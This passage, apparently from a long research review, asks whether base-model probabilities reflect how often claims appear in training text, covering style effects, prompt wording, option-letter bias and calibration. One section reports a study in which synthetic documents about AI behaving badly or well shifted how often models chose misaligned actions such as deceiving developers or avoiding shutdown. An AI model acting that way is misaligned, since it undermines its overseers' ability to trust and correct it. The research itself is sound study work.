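Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of 2,000 such people. For half of them, two biographies disagreed about a university or an employer. The team tracked the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, through the layers of GPT-2 XL. For people with conflicting biographies, the entropy rose towards 1 in the last eight layers. In a version of the model trained on only one biography per person, the entropy kept falling towards 0.

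If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers, which frequency matching predicts for two equally frequent claims. The figure is an average, though, and could also reflect some probability on unrelated answers. Real disputes also may not behave the same way. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with changing and disputed facts, which Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) had collected from Wikidata and Wikipedia for *DYNAMICQA*. Model components that specialised in one of the competing facts were far rarer for these than for the invented biographies.

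The invented biographies were all written in much the same style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when contradictory claims are written in different styles. They invented two contradictory sets of facts for each of 1,000 people, wrote five passages for each set in a style specific to that set, and fine-tuned a base model, Llama 2 7B, on all the passages. The contradictory claims were equally frequent, so a model that matched frequencies would favour neither style.

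The model gave newspaper-style facts a higher probability than novel-style ones in 63.9% of test sentences, and than social-media-style ones in 60.7%. It favored correctly spelled passages over misspelled ones in 59.5%, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. These figures are percentages of pairs, like Krestnikov's 72%, so they don't measure how much probability a formal style gains. The effect also varied a lot by subject, with the model favoring newspapers over novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers.

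When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, newspapers still won 64.8% of comparisons. Their advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from training, and not only from the plain test sentences resembling newspapers more than novels. If so, choosing a different prompt won't remove it. Suppose that 60 forum posts assert a myth, 40 newspaper articles reject it, and each article affects the model as much as 1.5 posts. The readout will be 50%, although the myth's prevalence is 60%. Larger models may be more affected, since the preference for newspapers grew with size among the Pythia models.

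Li and colleagues think models learn to rely on styles that usually agree with the rest of the text. To test this, they attributed conflicting claims to two groups of invented newspapers, and added neutral passages that supported one group or the other. When both groups had equal support, the model favoured neither. When nine in ten of the neutral passages supported one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about people the neutral passages didn't cover. Similarly, giving newspapers and novels equal support erased the preference for newspapers, and supporting the novels reversed it.

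An earlier experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) had a similar result. Two news sources contradicted each other about a set of chatbots, and between 50% and 100% of the unattributed descriptions in the fine-tuning text matched one of them. The model learned to give the answers of the source that matched more of these descriptions. "Reliable" in such experiments only means consistent with the rest of the text. A website that repeats common myths would count as reliable if most other pages repeated them too, and the model might then give the site's rarer claims more probability than their frequency warrants.

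### How often a claim must recur

Frequency matching also depends on the model having learned the claims. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers added invented facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters and varied the number of repetitions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, climbing quickly over the first 300 repetitions and levelling off at around 1,000.

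There is no sharp threshold for learning a fact, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats learning as a curve of recall against the number of times the fact has appeared. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong relationship between recall and the number of appearances in a natural corpus, beginning early in training. These studies concern facts that nothing else in the text contradicts, and larger models may need fewer repetitions. Still, an estimate for a subject with 20 relevant passages is probably much less reliable than one for a subject with 20,000, even if the views are divided in the same proportions.

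In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies and tracked their predictions through training. The models first learned which answers were common across the population, such as the most frequent birthplaces. They then made no progress in learning facts about individuals for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they began to learn where each person was born.

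The same could happen with a claim that few passages discuss. A model that hasn't learned what writers say about cracking knuckles might still predict "arthritis", because writers often warn that bad habits damage the body. The readout would then reflect health warnings in general.

Zucchet and colleagues found that when some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, models started learning about individuals sooner but learned more slowly about the people who appeared least. A model trained on a corpus with a few heavily discussed controversies could therefore give good estimates of prevalence for those controversies and poor ones for everything else.

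A model's confidence doesn't show that its answer reflects the training text. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make overconfident false predictions about people who weren't in the training text. A researcher could test for this by repeating the prompt with an invented habit, such as elbow tapping, in place of knuckle cracking. If the model assigns just as high a probability to the claim that elbow tapping causes arthritis, its answer about knuckle cracking isn't evidence of what writers say about it.

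Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about the earlier ones. All experiments that add contradictory text to a finished model, including those on style, therefore call for caution, because the text may affect the model differently than it would have during pretraining.

### Changing natural text

Other researchers have altered the balance of views in real or realistic training text and measured the effect on a model's answers. Unlike correlations between corpora and models, these experiments can show that the text caused the change. The researchers seldom specify the exact share of passages on each side, so there is usually no correct value to compare the model's answers with.

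Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news and Reddit posts. They measured the models' political leanings with a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives social and economic scores from −10 to 10. The scores generally moved toward the leaning of the training text. For example, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

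Most of the shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 with Reddit posts and 0.64 with news, and training on more text or making more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the original training is hard to override. The partisan text may also have been less one-sided than its labels, since a left-leaning newspaper may report both sides of an issue or never mention most of the 62 statements.

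Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the text more closely. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that differed in what it said about AI. One version had ordinary text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. Two more had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The team then described situations to each base model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

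| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Text about how AI systems behave clearly affected what the models predicted an AI would do, but the sizes of the changes don't fit frequency matching. Documents about bad behaviour moved the result by 6 points and those about good behaviour by 36, although each covered situation had about 2,800 documents of either kind. That is more than enough for a model to learn from, if the earlier figure of 1,000 repetitions applies here.

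As a rough check, treat the percentages as shares of text and let the added documents have a weight of $n$ relative to the ordinary text. Going from 45% to 51% requires

$$\frac{0.45 + n}{1 + n} = 0.51, \qquad n \approx 0.12$$

Adding the same weight of documents about good behaviour should then reduce the figure to 0.45/1.12, or 40%. The actual result was 9%. The calculation is crude because these are percentages of questions, but the gap is too wide for frequency alone to explain convincingly.

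The form of the test may explain part of it. Asking an assistant to pick an action resembles a quiz more than a news story about AI, and the models had trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is presumably rarely the harmful one. The documents about good and bad behaviour also differed in more than the behaviour they described. Many of those about good behaviour showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which may teach especially clearly how to answer a question that offers both.

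Tice and colleagues also found that synthetic text added only near the end of training had a larger effect on the base models' choices than about ten times as much text spread throughout training. In the theory of frequency matching, a passage counts the same whenever it appears. If late text has more influence in practice, log-probabilities and sampled answers will reflect the last stages of training more than the corpus as a whole. The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

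### From arithmetic to opinions

A popular myth is more like Krestnikov's false rule than like the random errors, because its believers all give the same answer. The results for false rules suggest that a model won't give the myth a lower probability just because it is false. Questions with one right answer and many different wrong ones, such as the date of a battle, are more like the random errors, so log-probabilities and sampled answer frequencies may well overstate how common the right answer is in the training text.

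Opinions are unlike both, since a model can't calculate whether taxes should rise. If correct solutions gained their advantage because the model could work them out, neither side of a political dispute should have that advantage. How each side writes could matter more. A view that appears mostly in newspapers and reports may get more probability than its share of the text, and one that appears mostly in forum posts may get less.

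Opinions are also predictable from their context, much as the last digit predicted the error in the arithmetic experiment. For example, a person's views on gun control predict their views on abortion well. Readouts of opinions may therefore be especially sensitive to the mix of sources that the prompt suggests.

A fairly simple experiment would settle most of this. Researchers would write natural passages that each assert one of two opposed claims, mix them in proportions such as 90 to 10 and 70 to 30, and train a good-sized base model on them along with ordinary text. They would repeat each claim often enough for the model to learn it, and report the average share of probability each claim receives, not the percentage of pairs in which the model favors one claim. The closest existing results, Krestnikov's for a single false rule, give probability shares only for an even split, where frequency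 matching and indifference to frequency both predict 50%.

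## How wording and format move the estimate

Researchers can only measure what a model has learned about a disputed claim through a prompt, and the prompt itself affects the result. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed over 250 studies of models without task-specific training and concluded that slight changes in phrasing can change a model's output. Some of these changes are errors in the estimate, but others reflect differences between the answers found in different kinds of document.

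### Rewording the question

Most evidence on the effects of paraphrasing comes from tests of accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' scores and their ranking. In another study, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

Changes in wording also shift the opinions a model expresses. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave two tuned models a political questionnaire with ten near-identical instructions, one of which, for example, replaced "your opinion" with "your view". The results differed by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same scale. Most of the instability came from a subset of the statements, so a prompt that gives stable answers on one claim may not on another.

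To measure how much wording matters, suppose that wording $i$ gives answer A with probability $p_i$. Pick a wording at random, sample one answer, and record 1 for A and 0 for anything else. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, the variance of that record is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

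Two wordings that give 90% and 50% have a total variance of 0.21, of which 0.17 is within wordings and 0.04 (19%) is between them. If both gave 70%, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from wording.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, applied the same split to free-text answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then added up the variances of those numbers. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with 12 samples per question. Averages of a few samples differ by chance, so even a model unaffected by wording would show some variance between paraphrases. Cox and colleagues put this baseline at one divided by the number of samples per paraphrase.

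With two paraphrases and six samples of each, the baseline is 16.7%. Paraphrase accounted for 34.0% of the base model's variance on TriviaQA and 25.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 38.0% and 32.1% for the chat model. The base model was less sensitive to paraphrase in every arrangement tested, but the gap was only about one percentage point with six paraphrases and two samples of each.

The chat model's share could be higher even if its answers don't shift more between wordings. In the example above, if the variance within wordings fell from 0.17 to 0.05 and the variance between them stayed at 0.04, the share due to wording would rise from 19% to 44%. A chat model would show this pattern if it gave nearly the same answer every time to the same wording. The result is still mildly encouraging for base-model readouts, although it comes from one small model and factual questions. The base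 model was also well above the baseline with two paraphrases, so a single wording isn't enough.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared prompts with a large web corpus and found no evidence that paraphrases improved accuracy by being closer to it. This result gives no support for choosing a single paraphrase by its closeness to the training text.

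### Negation

A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its negation. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (Ceron et al., 2024) tested models' consistency on policy statements with 72 prompt versions of each, including negations, paraphrases and statements of the opposite policy.

Models often fail negation tests for reasons unrelated to prevalence. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight tuned models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, and did so more often when it was more confident.

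*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that several base models also judged negated statements poorly, although a simple classifier could recover the truth almost perfectly from their internal activations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that 25 of 29 models did better when a prefix expressed the negation, as in "improbable", than when the word "not" did.

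Even if a model handled negation perfectly, its readouts for a claim and its negation might not add up to 100%, because people mostly write "cracking your knuckles does not" to correct somebody. That wording makes a debunking article more likely, so the readout reflects what such articles assert. A better check is to swap "harmful" for "harmless" in otherwise identical sentences, though this could also slightly change the kind of source the wording suggests.

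### Option letters and their order

Multiple-choice prompts give the answer options letters and an order. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested how much these matter with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. They prompted 43 base and tuned models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, with the questions and compared the probabilities of the option letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

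They first listed the options in the survey's own order. They measured how evenly a model spread its probability with normalised entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. People divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Yet each base model had a similar entropy on both questions. Entropy depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the question.

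They then repeated each question with the options in every possible order, up to a limit for long lists, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. For a question with $k$ options, they defined a model's A-bias as

$$\text{A-bias} = \overline{P(\text{“A”})} - \frac{1}{k}$$

where the bar marks an average over the orders. A model without letter or position bias would score zero. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

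"A" was also the first option, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran another test in which they shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Letters generally mattered more than positions, particularly in small models. The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because it begins so many English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", small models favoured "I". With less distinctive letters such as R, S and N, the letter bias fell somewhat, but the position bias grew.

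When averaged over the orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the size of the model, and closer to uniform than to the answers of the US population or of any state. Tuned models varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Eight other prompts, including one laid out as an interview, gave much the same results, but all of them still listed the options.

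A model that paid no attention to what the options said would also give uniform answers. Suppose it gives letter $j$ the probability $\pi_j$ regardless of which option has that letter. Each option has each letter equally often, so its average probability is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j = \frac{1}{k}$$

A 50% estimate from a balanced two-option prompt could mean that the training text is evenly divided between the two views or that the model's answer doesn't depend on what the options say.

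Averaging can itself flatten a real preference. Suppose a model's probabilities would favour a myth by 4 to 1 without any letter bias, and that being labelled "A" multiplies an answer's odds by 9. The myth then gets odds of 36 to 1, or 97%, when it is option A. When it is option B, its odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. The average is 64%, although the unbiased readout would be 80%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds recovers the right figure:

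$$\sqrt{36 \times \tfrac{4}{9}} = 4$$

This works only if the letter multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders. Such flattening may explain some of the uniform answers, but probably not all, because the larger models' answers were just as uniform despite weaker letter biases.

Uniform answers also affect comparisons between models and people. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. These are the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers are closest to uniform, so a model that had learned nothing about anyone's opinions would resemble them too. Similarly, *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models match people best on questions where people disagree most, and uniform answers would also produce this pattern.

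*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes another remedy for letter bias, PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter by shuffling the options of a few questions and then removes that preference from its answers to the other questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared a correction for letters with averaging over several orders. Both roughly halved the effect of the right answer's letter on accuracy, but averaging also removed about a third of the cases where reordering the options changed a model's answer, while the correction removed almost none. Averaging is therefore the safer choice for a readout, which concerns one question at a time. If an interface returns only text, *GYROval* (2026) describes shuffling the options as the only workable remedy.

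Rating scales need the same treatment. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of the answers, a small tuned model's average response moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used the reversed order for half the samples.

### Unfinished interviews

Option-letter probabilities are still unreliable in newer base models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested the Qwen3 family with 59 four-option questions on economic opinions from an American survey. The base models' letter probabilities matched the survey best at 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the error rose to about that of a uniform distribution, possibly because of a stronger position bias.

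The main test left out the answer options. The prompt was an interview that stopped where the participant's reply should begin, and the researchers sampled 100 replies to each question from Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3. They then used another language model to match each reply to one of the survey's answers, which worked for about 80% to 87% of replies on average.

The base models matched the survey somewhat better than a uniform distribution did. Their average total variation distance from the survey, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, was 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.27 for a uniform distribution. On a measure that treats neighbouring answers as near misses, they beat uniform in 20 of 21 comparisons. But a model could do well on that measure by always favouring the middle of the scale, so this result isn't strong evidence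 that the models used each question's content.

Better evidence comes from prompts that gave the participant an identity, such as an earlier reply of "I am a Democrat." The groups whose simulated answers differed most were generally those that differed most in the survey, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, though the simulated differences were about 70% as large. A base model's answers can therefore depend on the speaker's identity, at least when the prompt doesn't list any options.

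This test compared model answers with people's opinions, which may not match how common a view is in text. It still supports leaving the answer options out of the prompt, especially since Qwen3 14B did better in the interview format than when answering with letters.

### Examples, speakers and venues

Researchers often put a few solved examples before the question so that a base model will follow the format. The examples also suggest who is answering. Lin and colleagues varied the text before the TruthfulQA questions while using the same base model, the largest GPT-3. The last column of this table gives the share of informative answers that were also true.

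| Text before the question | True | Informative | Both | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |
| Ordinary trivia examples | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Opening of an online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
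| A careful "Professor Smith", with trivia examples | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

The share of true answers rises from 12.5% to 58.1%, but much of this increase comes from replies such as "I have no comment", which count as true. The last column leaves out most of these replies, so it is closer to a readout. The share there still triples, from 11% to 34%. Both columns give shares of questions, because Lin and colleagues took only the model's most probable answer to each one. A small shift in probability can change which answer is most probable.

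The trivia examples made the answers less truthful than no examples did, which is surprising because a quiz should suggest a reliable source. This is partly due to how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They selected 437 of the 817 by dropping candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly after those same trivia examples. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the gap in average truth score shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

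Paraphrasing the questions had much less effect than changing the text before them. GPT-3's answer was three seconds for both "How long is a goldfish's memory?" and "How long does a goldfish remember something?" We would expect this if the model's answer depended mainly on the kind of document the prompt suggested.

A web address in the prompt can suggest a venue more directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that adding an address barely changed an ordinary model's test scores, but that Wikipedia's address made its text less toxic. A cue can therefore change tone without much effect on accuracy, so researchers should check how it affects the log-probabilities or answer frequencies they are using.

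Even when a prompt mentions no venue, the resulting estimate may describe cautious, formal text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' writing across contexts and found that a "neutral" prompt produced text about as formal as news or school prompts did, with unusually many hedges.

The language of the prompt should matter too, since German text and English text can favour different views. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found no significant overall differences between multilingual models' opinions in English and in four other Western languages, though it found some on single issues. Those differences didn't reflect the ones surveys find between the countries' publics. Views may transfer between languages within the models, or the texts in those languages may be similar. If views transfer, a German prompt will reflect prevalence in a blend of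 German and English text rather than in German text alone.

### Noise or information

If equivalent wordings give different readouts for reasons unrelated to the training text, the variation is noise, and averaging over many wordings improves the estimate. But if a wording makes a different kind of document more likely, the change in the readout is information about the mixture of sources, and averaging loses that information.

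To tell the two apart, researchers can write several paraphrases in each of several registers, or styles suited to particular kinds of document. The table shows invented readouts for two myths, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and that reading in dim light ruins your eyes.

| Paraphrase | Knuckles, forum style | Knuckles, textbook style | Dim light, forum style | Dim light, textbook style |
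|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 8% | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 74% | 12% | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 70% | 11% | 41% | 49% |
| 4 | 70% | 9% | 37% | 39% |
| Average | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Both myths average 40% overall. This is a reasonable summary for the dim-light myth. Its readouts vary a lot between paraphrases, but neither register is consistently higher. If the paraphrases are a fair sample of possible wordings, the average of all eight has a standard error of about 3 points.

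In the knuckles example, forum posts assert the myth 70% of the time and textbooks 10%, so the 40% average describes neither. Register accounts for 99% of the variance among the eight readouts. If it had no effect, all four forum readouts would exceed all four textbook readouts only once in 70 times. The average equals the overall prevalence only if the two kinds of passage are equally common. With the earlier forum example's mix of four forum posts to one textbook passage, the overall prevalence would be 58%.

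Cox and colleagues average over paraphrases, assuming that each wording is equally likely. This is harmless for the dim-light readouts, but for the knuckle readouts it means assuming that half of the relevant text comes from textbooks.

A consistent difference between registers could still be an error if all the prompts in one register share a misleading cue. For example, if four forum openings all contain "everyone says", that phrase alone might raise the readout. The paraphrases in a register should therefore share as little as possible beyond the style. Reading some of the continuations also helps, since a forum-style prompt that produces textbook prose hasn't elicited the forum register.

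*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends testing a deliberate change to the prompt, such as mentioning Reddit, by comparing its effect with that of paraphrases that change a similar fraction of the words. If mentioning Reddit moves the readout by 6 points and such paraphrases often move it by 8, the 6-point shift is no reason to think that mentioning Reddit matters.

### A protocol for prompts

1. Choose the registers and paraphrases before looking at any results, and use the same set for every claim. Four paraphrases in each of at least two registers is a reasonable minimum. Write them as unfinished passages without listed options or solved examples, in the language of the text being studied.

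2. If the interface makes options unavoidable, put every option in every position equally often. Two options need two orders, and four options need at least four. Average the log-odds as well as the probabilities, and report both if they differ much.

3. Include control questions whose prevalence is known from counts in the model's own corpus or, failing that, in a similar public one. Avoid even splits, which a model that ignored the question would also return. Two controls at around 85% and 15% would show whether the readouts are too close to the middle. At least one should have a false majority answer, since a method that simply favoured the truth would otherwise pass.

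4. Report the average and the range for each register. Combine the registers into one figure only if there is a defensible estimate of how much of the relevant text each one represents, and state the weights.

5. If the controls fail, report the failure with the readouts. A control at 85% that comes back as 60% shows that the procedure understates that majority, but one such error isn't enough to correct the readouts for other claims.

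## What the calibration of base models shows

Few researchers have checked readouts against counted text, but many have checked models' probabilities against correct answers, and they often report that base models are well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats both this finding and the damage that later training does to calibration as established. In these tests, a well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. That doesn't show that a view with a 70% readout appears in 70% of passages.

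### Calibrated to what

A model is calibrated to correct answers if it is right on 70% of the questions where its top answer has a probability of 70%, on 90% of those where it has 90%, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. In the notation of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*,

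$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Questions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 60% | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |
| 40 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 0.4 × 10 = 4 points |

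The ECE is 6 percentage points, but it depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 questions in one bin, the average confidence is 74% and the accuracy is 72%. The ECE then falls to 2 points because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the individual probabilities are informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which gives it an ECE of zero. A model that has 90% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and is right that often in each half, also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two models. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.17, where lower is better.

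Calibration to the text has the same form, but the outcome is what a passage goes on to assert:

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is correct} \mid \text{probability } p) = p$$

$$\Pr(\text{the passage asserts the answer} \mid \text{probability } p) = p$$

This second property is closer to what an accurate readout requires, but it is still not enough. Suppose one myth appears in 90% of the relevant passages and another in 50%, with equally many passages on each. A model that gives both myths 70% is perfectly calibrated to the text, but both readouts are wrong by 20 percentage points.

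### Where truth and text part

A model whose probabilities match how often answers appear in its training text will also be calibrated to the truth if the answers that 70% of passages give are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other percentage. This is not guaranteed, but it is plausible for a broad set of exam questions, because much of the text that follows such questions comes from answer keys, which are mostly correct.

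Suppose 100 questions are chosen because the common answer is a myth, and 70% of the text on each question gives that myth. A model that matches the text assigns each myth a probability of 70%, so its top answer is always wrong. Its ECE is 70 points, although its readouts are perfect. A model that instead assigns each true answer 95% has an ECE of only 5 points, but its readout for each myth is at most 5%, compared with a prevalence of 70%.

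A broad calibration test can hide whether a model repeats popular myths. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each answer, and 50 of the questions concern popular myths. If it gets 70% of the other 950 right but gives the myth as its answer to all 50, its accuracy is 66.5% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 3.5 points. If it instead answers those 50 correctly, its accuracy is 71.5% and its ECE is 1.5 points. Most people would call the model well calibrated in both cases.

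### The early findings

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that the probabilities of T5, an older language model, were far from matching how often it was right.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When questions came with lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

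Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, and even the largest model gave that option too little probability. The good results may therefore have depended on comparing a few concrete answers. Kadavath and colleagues also thought it crucial to show the model the options, so that probability wouldn't be split among different wordings of the same answer.

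Their large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which is a problem for using calibration to support readouts of prevalence. If the models had given myths 70% on most of these questions, they would have been poorly calibrated, because far more than 30% of those top answers would have been wrong. So either the myths don't dominate the text, contrary to what Lin and colleagues assumed, or the lettered format led the models to predict what an answer key would say. In the second case, the models were calibrated to the truth at the expense of matching the text as a whole.

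OpenAI's 2023 announcement of *GPT-4* described the base model as "highly calibrated" and said that later training reduced its calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI tested the base model on multiple-choice benchmarks using lettered options and solved examples, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done. The announcement also reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. These results are compatible because a model can be calibrated over a broad range of questions and still do badly on a few hundred chosen to elicit wrong answers.

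Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Olmo 3, and found that none of the reports covered calibration. Evidence about newer base models comes mainly from outside researchers.

### Calibration of meanings

A lettered answer is a single token, but the answers a readout covers can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on such answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so it is 70% if 35 of the 50 mean Paris. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is correct on 70% of the questions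 where its confidence is 70%, and similarly at other levels of confidence.

Their explanation of why next-token training should produce this starts from a model that doesn't have it. Suppose that a model's semantic confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but it is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The top answer's share falls to 60%. The wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities, so the average loss changes only through the split between the top answer and the rest:

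$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

The adjustment lowers the loss, so it could not improve a model that had already minimised its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs.

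Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on whether the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. To make Paris less likely, the model has to change the probability of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do this correctly, it needs to estimate how often its answer will end up meaning Paris, though it doesn't need to know the right answer. This should be easy for a question about a capital city, but for a long calculation the model may be unable to predict the result until it has done most of the steps.

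To test this condition, the team gave base models of five sizes a small trainable add-on and trained it to predict how the model's answers to a school mathematics problem would be distributed, given only the problem. The better the add-on could learn this, the better calibrated the model generally was.

The main experiment consisted of over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were not better calibrated, which makes sense because a weak model can be calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. Many tuned models were overconfident.

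Base models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned through the mathematics problems before answering. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different one. If the right answer is the most common on nearly every problem but gets only 60% of the samples, the model's confidence is close to 40 points below its accuracy.

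### What semantic calibration adds

These results support one part of the readout, adding up the probabilities of different wordings, which gives a meaningful number even for small models and full-sentence answers. If surface-form splitting or sampling errors regularly corrupted the totals, the models could hardly have been so well calibrated.

The failure with reasoning is a reason to be cautious about long continuations. A model that begins an essay on knuckle-cracking may not be able to predict which side the essay will take, and small errors as it writes could change how often its essays take each side. Nobody seems to have tested this on disputed claims, but it is safer to end the prompt just before the passage takes a side.

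The theory concerns calibration to text. On a trivia dataset, the text that follows a question is the reference answer, so a model calibrated to the data is also calibrated to the truth. The two would differ on questions where a myth is the popular answer. Nakkiran and colleagues say that poor calibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory, but they didn't test it.

The theory requires the test questions to resemble the training text, and every prompt contained five solved examples. The experiments therefore show calibration for text that looks like a quiz with correct answers, which leaves open how the same models would divide probability among answers in the middle of a forum post.

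The result also covers only the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that expecting every answer's probability to be calibrated is too much, because the model would have to learn far too many separate adjustments. This limit doesn't matter when there are only two possible answers, since one share determines the other. But if a readout gives three views 60%, 30% and 10%, calibration is no evidence that the view with 30% is more common than the one with 10%, even if the 60% is right.

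### Marbles and dice

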